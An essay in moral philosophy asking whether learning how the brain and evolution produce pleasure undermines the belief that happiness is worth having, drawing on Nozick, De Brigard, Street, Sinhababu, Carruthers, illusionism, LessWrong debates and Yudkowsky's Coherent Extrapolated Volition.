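To find out whether neural explanations reduce pleasure, an experimenter would have to teach one group how the brain produces pleasure and a comparison group something equally absorbing, such as how tides work. Both groups would then do something pleasant, such as listening to music. If she measured their enjoyment only right after the lesson, any reduction might be due to distraction, because people who are thinking about nerve cells are not attending to the music. She would do better to measure it again some weeks later, when they still remembered the facts but were no longer constantly thinking about them.

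She would also need to ask participants separately whether they still thought pleasure worth having for its own sake, because someone could enjoy the music less but value enjoyment as highly as ever, or, like Ruth, enjoy it just as much but begin to wonder whether the enjoyment was worth seeking.

Suppose the students who had learned neuroscience enjoyed the music 20 per cent less, even weeks later. Ruth would then have a reason to avoid such courses. But this reason depends on the value of the pleasure she would lose, so it can't also support the conclusion that pleasure has no value. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, reaches a similar conclusion about the paradox of hedonism, the idea that people who aim at pleasure tend to get less of it. He regards it as a contingent practical problem that doesn't undermine the theory that pleasure is what makes a life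 good for the person living it. If the students enjoyed the music more, that wouldn't refute premise 2 of the argument from mechanism, because a critic who thinks enjoyment is worthless would say they now had more of something worthless.

Experiments could still help Ruth indirectly, by showing what kind of change she has undergone. If people lost interest in happiness just as often after a lecture of impressive-sounding nonsense about the brain as after an accurate one, she would have grounds to suspect that the tone of her course had affected her more than its content. If the only people who changed their minds were those who had believed that good moods came from an immortal soul, that would suggest the lecture had corrected a belief on which their valuing of happiness depended. Ruth could then ask herself whether she had ever held that belief. In either case, somebody would still have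 to judge which changes were corrections, as critics of Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy pointed out.

### Learning that your life is machine-made

Philosophers have long used a thought experiment about the causes of happiness from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, unaware that you were there, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just have the experience of it.

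According to Buscicchi, philosophers for decades took this as a decisive argument against prudential hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person. Even if the argument works, it shows at most that pleasure is not the only such good. A woman who refuses the machine may do so because she also values truth and friendship. She can still think that happiness is worth having for its own sake, which is all that Ruth used to believe.

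In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard turned the thought experiment round, in a paper called "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?". He asked students to imagine that a stranger comes to the door and tells them that they have been in such a machine all along, by mistake. They can stay connected, in which case they will forget the conversation, or they can return to reality. De Brigard gave different students different information about the life outside:

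| Life outside the machine | Chose to stay connected |
|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| No details given | 46% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people refuse to enter the machine because they care more about reality than about anything the machine could offer, most people already inside should want to leave. About half of those asked to imagine being inside did not, even when told they were wealthy in real life. De Brigard proposed that people are attached to the life they have, a preference psychologists call status quo bias. A person with this preference will keep her familiar life whether it is real, as in Nozick's version, or simulated, as in De Brigard's.

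Status quo bias can't fully explain the answers, because about half of the students in two of the groups chose to leave everything they knew. The outside life also mattered, since fewer students chose to leave when it meant waking up in prison. There were few students, and the question concerned a situation that none of them could seriously expect to face. Those who stayed may have been thinking more of their parents and friends than of their own pleasure, even though the story implied that these people were part of the program.

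De Brigard's students were still closer to Ruth's position than Nozick's readers were, because they imagined *finding out* how their experiences came about. But they imagined a much worse discovery. Ruth's course did not reveal that her brother was an illusion or that she had never lived by the sea. A student who would leave the machine to meet real people would not have that reason to give up Ruth's happiness, which already comes from real people and a real beach.

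Other experiments also suggest that people object more to losing contact with reality than to happiness having an artificial cause. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences without cutting them off from the world than to enter the machine. But a majority can be wrong about value, and a preference caused by status quo bias is poor evidence of what is worth having. De Brigard's result therefore mainly weakens an argument that relied on people's preferences, and doesn't show that happiness is worth choosing.

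### Anhedonia

Some people may say they no longer see the point of happiness because they have anhedonia, a marked loss of pleasure or interest in things they used to enjoy, and not because they were persuaded by an argument. Anhedonia and low mood are the two central symptoms of major depression, and anhedonia also occurs in schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease.

Suppose that a few months after her course Ruth tells her doctor that she has stopped caring about happiness because it is only a brain process. The doctor might ask when she stopped enjoying her walks. If that happened before she ever thought about nerve cells, the argument can't have caused it, though she may have used the argument to explain it. The doctor might also ask whether she still enjoys food, music and company, since anhedonia often spreads to these, while a change of mind about what is worth pursuing needn't affect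 them. And if Ruth's interest in happiness came back after treatment, without her having heard any new objection to premise 2, she would have some evidence that the premise had not caused her to lose it.

These signs are imperfect. An argument could cause misery that develops into depression, and a depressed person can still reason well. Dismissing Ruth's argument because it occurred to her while she was ill would be the mistake that James called medical materialism, this time made in defence of happiness. Her doctor can treat the depression without having an opinion on the argument. Her friends can also discuss the argument with her and not pretend that this will cure her.

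*Reconsidering Anhedonia in Depression* (Treadway and Zald, 2011) points out that the clinical term has also covered both a reduced capacity to enjoy things and a reduced motivation to seek them. It notes that depressed patients often rate sweet tastes as highly as healthy people do. So Ruth might stay at home because the beach no longer attracts her and conclude that she has seen through happiness, even though she would still enjoy the beach if she went. She could find out by letting her brother persuade her to go one Sunday.

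## 2006 to 2026: arguments that pleasure only seems good

Suppose Ruth is healthy and enjoys the beach as much as ever, but suspects that evolution is the only reason she believes happiness is good. Her suspicion is about the belief, not the feeling, so supporting it would take a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by explaining its origin. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated such arguments with a story about a pill.

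In Joyce's story, one pill makes people believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. You believe that he lost, but then you find out that someone once slipped you the second pill and that you have no other grounds for your belief. You would believe the same thing if Napoleon had won, so you should stop trusting the belief until you find evidence, but you shouldn't conclude that he won.

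Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, identifies two premises in debunking arguments: a certain process explains why a person holds a belief, and that process doesn't track the truth. The process has to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for good reasons. Some people have suggested, for example, that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonizing skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Kahane replies that the disease might only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had good reason to believe, so anyone who wants to reject Marx's claims must find flaws in his reasons.

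Someone who has taken the Waterloo pill can check the resulting belief in a library, but Ruth can't look up whether happiness is good. Kahane points out that beliefs about what is good or bad in itself seem to rest on intuition, and that it is hard to see what independent principle could support the belief that pain is bad in itself. If evolution explains Ruth's intuition about happiness, and evolution doesn't track truths about value, her belief may have no other support.

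One such explanation might be that ancestors who took the pleasure of eating as a reason to stop would have left few descendants. Ruth may therefore have inherited a tendency to think happiness is good that would be just as strong if happiness were worthless.

### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) uses explanations of this kind to argue against realism, the theory that some truths about value do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes. These attitudes include desires, feelings of approval and judgements about what is good. A realist about happiness thinks it would be good even if no one who reflected carefully wanted it or judged it good.

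Street first argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People in very different cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay favours. We would expect this if such judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce. Selection probably acted on simpler tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and these later shaped what people judged. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the circumstances demanded killing another man's children. Street admits that the details are speculative, and she makes her conclusions conditional on some account of this sort being true.

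A realist must then say how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, Street says, trusting our evolved judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Realists could reply that rational reflection can correct our evaluative judgements, but reflection can only test some of them against others, so it is unreliable too if evolution has distorted most of them.

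The realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who recognized truths about value. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that evolution might have selected us for our ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. Street thinks a simpler explanation is scientifically better. On her account, evaluative judgements link circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. A woman who takes her child's cry as a reason to come running will probably raise more children, whether or not there is an independent truth about what she should do. Adding such a truth complicates the explanation without explaining anything more.

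Street thinks any good scientific explanation of our evaluative judgements, evolutionary or not, would raise the problem, provided that the causes had influenced enough of those judgements and the explanation didn't mention independent truths about value. Neuroscience could therefore raise it too, but only by explaining why Ruth *judges* happiness to be good, and her course mostly explained why she feels happy.

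### Minding pain and welcoming pleasure

Realists often appeal to pain because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street proposes that pain is a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to avoid, lessen or stop it. She argues that realists face a problem whether or not they accept this account.

If they reject it, they must allow that a person could be in pain and not mind. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a drug that makes a man with a broken leg enjoy the sensation. He should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but she finds it implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it. Evolution also explains why the rest of us dislike such sensations, since a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few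 descendants.

If realists accept her definition, a sensation is a pain only when the creature has a negative attitude towards it. The badness of pain then depends partly on an attitude, which seems to be what realists deny.

Street says a parallel argument applies to pleasure, understood as a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to cause, intensify or continue it. Suppose Ruth could have exactly the sensation she has on the beach without welcoming it at all. It is hard to see why she should then seek it out. If she couldn't have it without welcoming it, its value depends partly on her welcoming it.

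But a realist could agree that value depends on simple attitudes like this. A baby with colic has no opinions about value, but it minds its pain. A realist can say that the pain is bad because the baby minds it, and would still be bad if every adult sincerely judged that it wasn't. Street counts both the baby's reaction and the adults' judgement as evaluative attitudes. If we distinguish them, Ruth's happiness could be good because she welcomes it, and remain good even after she talks herself into thinking it worthless.

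It is also unclear what welcoming involves. In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz describe Amy, who spends a delightful day at an amusement park, and Twin Amy, whose conscious experience that day is exactly the same. If pleasure depends on an attitude that need not feel like anything, such as a disposition to keep doing what one is doing, Twin Amy might have the opposite disposition. Her day would then be miserable even though it felt just like Amy's, which Pallies and Dietz can make little sense of.

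They think a theorist can avoid the problem by saying the attitude always comes with a certain feeling. This option seems open to Street, who says the simplest kind of valuing might involve a conscious experience of being pushed or pulled towards some behaviour. But if Ruth's welcome is something she feels, Street's account of pleasure moves closer to the view that happiness is good because of how it feels.

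### What a debunked belief leaves behind

Street concludes that value depends on valuing, not that nothing is good. On one version of this view, something is valuable for a person if they would still judge it valuable after testing all their evaluative judgements against one another and against the facts. Evolution gave us many of the attitudes we start from, but it didn't have to lead us to truths about value that already existed, because there were none before creatures began to value things. On this view, it is therefore no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that evolution led us to think so.

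On this view, Ruth should ask whether her wish for happiness survives comparison with the other things she cares about, such as her brother and her work. If it does, happiness is worth having in the only sense Street recognizes. Kahane makes the related point that debunking in general presupposes objective truths about value, since an attitude cannot be faulted for failing to match truths that don't exist. People who deny that there are such truths are trying to explain what our ordinary talk about value means, and their theory should leave unchanged Ruth's belief that happiness is good.

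But Ruth may be a realist and find the comparison with the boat convincing. She would then lose her justification for believing that happiness is good, but she would not gain one for believing that it isn't, because debunking arguments are, as Kahane says, "purely negative". So debunking her belief would not establish the third step of the argument from mechanism, that happiness is *not* worth having for its own sake. Her belief in premise 2, that the output of a physical or evolved process has no such worth, is also an evaluative belief, and she would have to ask where it came from.

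Some philosophers have hoped to use debunking more selectively. Roger Crisp suggested that people think achievement is good apart from any pleasure it brings only because this attitude helped early societies to prosper. If we debunked enough other supposed goods in this way, pleasure might be the only one left. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer similarly appealed to evolution to argue against the view that we may favour ourselves and our families, while defending a principle of universal benevolence.

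Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, argues that their evolutionary argument against favouring ourselves defeats itself. If it works, it also undermines our conviction that suffering is bad, and any way of defending that conviction would also defeat the argument. A principle of benefiting everyone is little use to people who have no justified beliefs about what benefits anyone.

Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, utilitarianism, and normative uncertainty*, reply that utilitarianism can still guide us if rational people take account of their uncertainty about value. On one view they consider, a person should weight how much each theory favours an option by how likely she thinks the theory is. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that happiness is good and a 90 per cent chance that nothing matters. If nothing matters, she has no reason to choose either way,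 so on this view she should decide whether to keep living by the sea as if happiness is good.

This reasoning fails if debunking leaves Ruth unable to tell whether happiness is more likely to be good than bad. She would then have no reason of this kind either to seek happiness or to give it up. Unless she went by what she wanted, she might as well toss a coin to choose between living by the sea and moving inland.

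### Whether we can feel that pleasure is good

Debunking arguments would not undermine our belief in every value if we could know that something is good without relying on evolved intuitions. Several philosophers think we can know this about pleasure, because anyone who feels it can tell that it is good.

Katz's 2008 reply to Joyce, *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, considers the charge that we project our feelings onto the world. A man who is disgusted by a dish may wrongly conclude that the dish itself is vile. But when Ruth thinks that her good mood is good, there is no outside object for her to be wrong about. Katz adds that the idea of projection seems to presuppose some real value that we wrongly attribute to outside objects, and he thinks this value could be the goodness of pleasure and the badness of suffering.

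Katz also denies that Street's explanation must be better because it is simpler. If a brain state, the pleasant feeling and its goodness are the same thing under different concepts, a world with the goodness is no more complicated than a world with the brain state.

Katz thinks neuroscience could help settle the question. Our beliefs about pleasure would be less credible if they turned out to come from a recently evolved tendency to make up shared stories that help us cooperate, and more credible if they respond to emotional states that lie deep in our biology. There is evidence that liking and wanting have partly separate brain systems, and a craving can be satisfied without any pleasure. Katz takes this as some support for his view that the goodness of pleasure doesn't come from satisfying desire. But a brain system can be old and deep without producing anything good, as the systems behind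 terror show. Katz also admits that he may only be exchanging one evolutionary just-so story for another.

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu gives a more definite account of how we know that pleasure is good. He thinks people disagree about morality so widely that we should give up every moral belief that doesn't come from a reliable process. He finds only phenomenal introspection, or attending to what our experience is like, reliable enough to get a moral theory started. Just as someone looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright, he says, someone enjoying a massage can notice that her experience is good.

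Street had considered the suggestion that our knowledge of value is a by-product of some other ability. She replied that an ability to detect value would have to be highly specialized and, like the eye, could not have arisen by accident. Sinhababu answers that no special ability is needed. He argues that selection favoured reliable introspection, because animals that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed poor beliefs about their surroundings, and that we also learn about pleasure through introspection. He attributes the belief that some pleasures are bad, such as the pleasure of sex, to guilt or disgust. He reports that when he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something that tastes good and becomes convinced again.

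Sinhababu's later essay *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* calls this the Reliability Argument. The argument is that the same process gives us both the nonmoral belief that sounds have volume and the moral belief that pleasure is good.

His remedy would probably not work on Ruth. Her walks already feel good, but she doubts whether feeling good makes an experience worth having for its own sake. She can notice that an experience of yellow is bright without learning whether to seek bright experiences, and she could say the same about noticing that an experience is pleasant.

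Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, denies that there is any such gap. She imagines a scientist who lists all the qualities of human experience and can describe one only as "good" and another only as "bad". Rawlette thinks these qualities give us our ideas of intrinsic goodness and badness. If someone insisted that pleasure was in no way intrinsically good, she would suspect they were talking about some other feeling. This seems hasty. A severe man might eat a peach, feel what everyone else feels, call it delicious and still think the feeling worth nothing. He may be wrong about its value, but he seems to be talking about the same feeling as everyone else.

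Carlsmith also argued in 2022 that if the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself, as some realists think, then direct acquaintance with the pleasure doesn't explain how we know about its value. Sinhababu avoids this difficulty by suggesting that goodness and pleasure are identical, as water and H2O are. But he concedes that identity alone doesn't explain the knowledge, since a person can know that water is present without being able to tell that H2O is. Likewise, Ruth could be directly acquainted with goodness on every walk without being able to tell that it was goodness.

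These objections leave Katz and Sinhababu with a useful point about evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that pursued pleasant things, and a fox can do that without believing that pleasure is good in itself. People do form this belief, often while enjoying something. Street would answer that the belief grew out of the kind of motivation a fox has. The defenders of pleasure think it is a response to the feeling itself, and the evolutionary evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

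### Pleasure as a measure of fitness

Hume thought that a passion represents nothing and so can't be false. If pleasure does represent something, Ruth's happiness might be mistaken in a way that Hume didn't allow. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers argues that pleasure and displeasure represent adaptive value and disvalue. These are roughly how much something helps or harms an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing.

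On Carruthers's account, the pleasure a thirsty dog takes in water carries information about adaptive value, which explains how the pleasure can guide the dog's choices and teach it where to drink. The dog feels only a quality that can be stronger or weaker, and doesn't think about its chances of reproducing. Carruthers thinks the information a pleasure carries also makes it correct or incorrect. The pleasure of tasting an artificial sweetener would be a simple example of an incorrect one, because the sweetener tastes like food that an animal can live on but contains almost no energy.

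Carruthers thinks that pleasure explains desire. On his account, when Ruth considers a walk, her brain responds to the thought with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how she represents the walk. That representation is her desire to go. He rejects the common view among philosophers that desire explains pleasure, so that a pleasure is an experience we want to have or to continue. A clerk may take pleasure in finishing a tedious pile of forms without wanting to go on finishing forms.

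Perhaps Ruth enjoys the shore because coasts offered her ancestors plenty of food. Her enjoyment would then be evidence about what helped them reproduce. That evidence is of little use to her, because she buys her food in a supermarket and doesn't care how many descendants she leaves, and she would be right to ignore it when deciding where to get food. But she never wanted happiness for the sake of this evidence, so she has no reason to want happiness less just because the evidence is of little use to her.

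Someone could object that happiness is only this kind of evidence. On this view, a walk's feeling good consists in Ruth's brain representing it as helpful to her survival and reproduction. Once she sees that she doesn't care whether it helps with these, nothing is left in her happiness for her to value. This view resembles Korsgaard's suggestion that pain is the perception of a reason.

A case that Rawlette describes counts against the objection. Leprosy can leave people unable to feel pain in their hands and feet, and they then injure themselves badly without noticing. Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks with sensors that warned patients when they were doing something harmful. The patients carried on despite the warnings, so they could have accurate information about damage without finding anything awful in it. Brand and his colleagues then tried a system that caused pain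 in a part of the body that still had feeling. The patients preferred to switch it off, giving up the information to be rid of the pain.

Carruthers's theory also makes it harder for Ruth to reject happiness on the grounds that it reflects an ancestral concern. Suppose she wants to stop serving the interests of her genes. On his account, that desire also includes pleasure, so it too represents adaptive value, correctly or incorrectly. She may still prefer independence to happiness, but she can't justify the preference by saying that only her wish for happiness represents adaptive value.

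### Illusionism

Carruthers, Katz and Sinhababu all think that pleasure can feel like something. Philosophers call the felt aspect of experience, such as what it is like to smell a rose or to be in pain, phenomenal consciousness. Illusionists believe that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and the philosopher Keith Frankish published an influential account of it in 2016.

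*The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (Kammerer 2019) explains Frankish's distinction between two versions of illusionism. Weak illusionists think that phenomenal consciousness exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have. Strong illusionists think that it doesn't exist at all. On the strong view, when Ruth jams her finger in a door, her brain enters a physical state that introspection represents as having a special felt quality. The state is real and has effects, but nothing has that quality. Frankish calls such states quasi-phenomenal.

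Illusionists therefore have to explain why brain activity seems to give rise to felt qualities, not how it does. Kammerer (2018), in *Can you believe it?*, argues that two of the most promising illusionist theories fail to explain why we find it so difficult to accept that consciousness is an illusion. Illusionism remains a minority view, but it has attracted growing interest because it offers physicalists, who think everything is physical, a simple way to deal with the part of the mind that is hardest to reconcile with their view.

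If strong illusionism is true, introspection is less trustworthy than Sinhababu's argument requires. He says distrusting it is about as radical as distrusting vision. But people can reliably tell ripe fruit from unripe by sight without learning what colour is. Introspection might similarly let Ruth reliably tell whether she is in a pleasant state or a painful one, yet misrepresent what those states are like. Telling them apart is useful to an animal, so natural selection would explain that ability better than it would explain accuracy about what the states are like.

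Illusionism also threatens happiness in a way that debunking doesn't. The Waterloo pill leaves it open whether Napoleon lost, whereas strong illusionism says that a quality Ruth may have valued has never existed. Kammerer argues that illusionists must therefore take a position on whether that quality is what makes anything good:

- They may agree that some ordinary felt qualities, such as those of pleasure and pain, would be enough to make a situation good or bad. Nobody's happiness has ever been good for that reason, if illusionism is true, though friendship or knowledge might still be good.
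- They may agree that nothing else could make a situation good or bad. In that case nothing has ever been good or bad.
- They may deny that value depends on felt qualities. Happiness could then be as good as we thought, but they have to explain why so many people believe that pain is bad because of how it feels.

Kammerer doesn't think the difficulty shows that illusionism is false, but others have treated illusionism's consequences as a reason to reject it. The philosopher Galen Strawson complained that if Daniel Dennett, a leading illusionist, is right, no one has ever really suffered.

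Illusionists can reply that people have suffered, and were wrong only about what suffering is. Chemists once thought that a burning log released a substance called phlogiston. There was no phlogiston, but logs still burned, and the fire could still injure people. When Ruth has a toothache, she can't concentrate, she lies awake and she longs for it to stop. An illusionist can accept all of this and say that a toothache is bad because of these effects. Philosophers call states identified by what they do functional states, and on this view such states can matter without being phenomenal.

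Suppose a dentist offers Ruth one of two drugs. The first would remove only her impression that her toothache has an indescribable inner quality, and she would go on groaning and longing for it to stop. The second would end the groaning and longing but leave the impression. She would probably take the second, and an illusionist can say that this shows what she really minded. A realist about consciousness will answer that Ruth can't imagine taking the first drug without imagining herself still in pain. If she is imagining a feeling in both cases, her choice can't show that the feeling doesn't matter.

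Illusionists also need to say which functional states matter. A toy car can have a sensor that makes it turn towards the light and resist being pushed away, but few people would think that reaching the light was good for the car. An illusionist might require a much richer state that affects attention, memory, mood and plans, or might base value on what a creature wants. Wanting something for its own sake doesn't obviously require phenomenal consciousness, but anyone who bases value on wants must answer the objections to desire-based theories. Kammerer reports that several philosophers who are not illusionists, including Carruthers, have also played down the importance of phenomenal consciousness for value.

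Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, says that every plausible physicalist theory of consciousness must include some illusionism, and that some theories include so much that the difference between weak and strong illusionism is merely verbal. If that is right, a weak illusionist who says that pleasant feelings exist but are not what they seem may agree about everything that happens in Ruth's brain with a strong illusionist who says that there are only states that seem to be pleasant feelings. Parfit's principle that reality matters, and not how we describe it, would then apply, and Ruth would have no reason to value her good moods under the first description and dismiss them under the second.

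If the difference is more than verbal, strong illusionism could give Ruth a positive reason to give up one of her aims, which debunking can't. She would need to have wanted happiness only for its phenomenal quality. If strong illusionism is true, that quality doesn't exist, so she could never achieve her aim, and once she knew this she should stop trying. She would still have to decide what to think about the states she had been in all along. On the beach her worries about money stop, she notices the light on the water and she wants to stay. All of this is compatible with illusionism, and Ruth might find that it was enough of what she had wanted when she moved to the sea.

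## 2007 to 2015: the online dispute over happiness as a terminal value

People on LessWrong argued about happiness in essays and long comment threads, and some held positions that philosophers usually have to imagine. One commenter denied that happiness exists. Another said he had never been happy and asked why he should want to be.

### The pill that simulates discovery

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a talk in which the futurist Greg Stock argued that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

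The pill, like Nozick's experience machine, separates a feeling from the thing it is normally about. Yudkowsky uses it to ask whether we should care about the things that make us happy apart from the happiness they bring, and he thinks we can. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he values the pain relief, but his main reason may be that he wants to finish the essay. Similarly, people usually become happier when they get what they want, but this doesn't show that happiness was all they wanted. To show that, someone would have to prove that no other consequence ever mattered to them. The claim that we want only our own happiness also makes it hard to explain how we care about other people, rather than using them to get a warm glow.

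Yudkowsky still thinks feelings matter. He concludes that he wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody would ever see them. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. He ends by listing terminal values, including art, science, love, freedom and friendship, and says that none of them reduces to anything else.

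The essay denies that happiness is the only good, but it doesn't suggest giving happiness up. If Ruth also has several terminal values, she could stop valuing happiness and still have reasons to act, unlike C. S. Lewis's Conditioners, who had explained away every value they had. But she might lose more than she expected, because if a friendship has its full value only when the friends enjoy it, then someone who thinks enjoyment is worthless should also value her friendships less.

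### What happiness is for

One of the first commenters on the essay complained that too few people ask what the function of happiness is. They argued that pleasure is a method for getting us to seek out certain behaviours, and that seeking happiness as an end in itself is usually "extremely destructive". Someone replied that the evolutionary function of happiness is clear but the meaning we give it is a separate matter. The original commenter then asked whether we also assign a function to the pancreas, or whether it simply carries one out.

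A pancreas makes insulin whatever anyone thinks about it, but a woman with diabetes injects insulin to stay alive, not to help her pancreas fulfil its function. She would go on injecting even if biologists discovered that the organ had first evolved to do something else. Ruth can likewise accept that pleasure evolved to guide behaviour without making that her reason for wanting pleasure.

The charge that seeking happiness is destructive does not depend on the function of happiness. When another reader asked whether the problem was that seeking happiness makes people unhappy, the commenter answered that it kills them or harms them in subtler ways. If that were true, Ruth should be more careful about how she pursues happiness, but a doctor could tell her this without knowing anything about evolution.

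Another commenter suggested that "happiness" may just be our word for the final reason behind any action. On this definition, nobody could give up happiness. If Ruth moved inland to write a book that made her miserable, she would still be pursuing happiness, because the book would be her final reason for moving. But she would have lost the pleasant feeling, which is what she has been asking about.

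The same commenter then made an eliminative argument from mechanism. He said that his brain makes him feel happy about eating, and that he eats because of this mechanism and not because of the happiness, which "doesn't actually exist". But if his brain makes him feel happy about eating, then he does feel happy. His argument is like saying that fast-moving molecules expand a balloon, so the heat of the air has nothing to do with it. He also said he normally wouldn't take Stock's pill, because he enjoys feeling that his state of mind comes from his own thoughts. So he was still deciding partly by what he enjoyed, even after denying that happiness exists.

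### A man who had never been happy

In April 2012, a LessWrong member called Klevador posted *Be Happier*, a long digest of research on happiness. It advises readers to spend money on people close to them, divide good experiences into smaller pleasures, and "actively want to be happier". It doesn't argue that happiness is worth wanting, and a commenter asked why one should want to be happy and what good happiness is.

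He was thirty and said he had never experienced happiness. He later described himself as clinically anhedonic. To disclose his bias, he said that the happy people he had met seemed complacent and unambitious to him. He valued usefulness, meaning the greatest possible capacity to affect the world.

Someone offered another explanation for the observation that happy people tend to be less ambitious. People who want little can more easily get what they want, so they will be happier on average than ambitious people. If so, happiness may not have made them unambitious, and an ambitious person would gain nothing by avoiding it.

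Others told him that happiness is useful. One commenter reported thinking more clearly when happy, and another quoted research that links happiness to better health, creativity and decisions. This was a fair answer to a man who valued usefulness, but it gave him no more reason to want happiness than to take a tonic that had the same benefits without making him feel anything.

Most replies said that happiness is a terminal value for many people and that the explanation stops there. The original poster called this hand-waving and said they might as well answer "because magic". One commenter then said that the only useful answer was causal, roughly that people with different preferences had not lived long enough to have many children. The commenter saw no further reasoning to give, because anyone who keeps asking why eventually reaches goals from which the others derive, and people don't have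 to justify those goals to anybody. Another commenter added that if the poster didn't share the goal, that was a fact about his mind and not a disagreement about happiness.

He answered that evolution had also given us "rapine and slaughter", which we restrain to create a better society, and asked why happiness should "get a free pass from this inspection". One defender of happiness admitted that it probably shouldn't.

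That was reasonable to admit, but it doesn't count against happiness. We restrain violence because it harms its victims, not because it evolved. Parents' love for their children evolved too, and we encourage it. So the inspection he described is an inspection of effects, and Ruth's happiness can be judged the same way. Her walks harm nobody. If she could be happy only by neglecting her brother, that would count against being happy in that way. Much of what is wrong with slaughter is the suffering it causes, so anyone who condemns it for that reason already treats feelings as important.

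### Where each side begged the question

The man who had never been happy asked what *use* happiness was. Nothing that people value only for its own sake can pass this test, because being useful means leading to something else. He made an exception for usefulness itself, which he called a "self-proving" value because being useful is obviously useful. But being pleasant is just as obviously pleasant, and neither statement tells us what is good. A crowbar is useful to a burglar, but whether that is good depends on whether the burglary is. Another commenter pointed out that the test for a self-proving value would have to be "Is it valuable?", not "Is it useful?"

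He also argued that a terminal value must be something of which more is always better, and that a person can be too happy. But Ruth could value happiness for its own sake and still be too happy one afternoon because of its effects, for example if her good mood made her forget to collect her brother from hospital. His other argument was that people on the forum can't think pleasure is good in itself, because they reject wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure system directly and doing little else. But someone with several terminal values, as Yudkowsky said he had, can think pleasure is good in itself and still refuse wireheading because she would have to give up the others.

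His opponents also made an assumption, that describing what people want would answer his question of whether happiness is good. If value exists only in minds, as one of them said, then such a description may be the best answer available. But he thought that a thing has intrinsic value merely by being what it is, and neither side gave the other a reason to change its view.

The reply that people don't have to justify their basic preferences works best for those who are content with them. It doesn't show why a man without the preference should acquire it, or whether Ruth, who is beginning to doubt hers, should keep it. In another discussion on the forum, someone asked why we should let emotions that arose by chance control us, and answered that this was the wrong question, since they do control us. That answer doesn't help Ruth choose between two job offers, because she still has to make the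 choice even though her emotions will influence it.

Ruth has an advantage over the man who had never been happy, because she knows how happiness feels. Her doubt is about something else. If Sinhababu is right that we learn the goodness of pleasure by feeling it, then no comment could have taught the man what he wanted to know, just as no comment could teach someone born blind what is so special about yellow.

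### Coherent extrapolated volition

Several of the replies treated wanting happiness as enough to settle the question, even though people often want things because they are ignorant or confused. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had proposed a way to allow for this. He thought that a very powerful artificial intelligence deciding what to do for humanity should begin by working out what people would want under better conditions, rather than follow a list of moral principles chosen by its programmers, who might choose badly.

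Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Extrapolating people's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured further together. The volition is coherent to the extent that many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky includes the condition about who they wish to be because people have some desires they would rather not have. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but in fact Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he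 hopes to become a person who doesn't hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had wanted, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of his volition.

Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to a person's present self its "distance". Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him about the diamond, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that such distant wishes should count for little as reasons to do something, though they can count for more as reasons not to. Suppose our remote future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it may be a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have.

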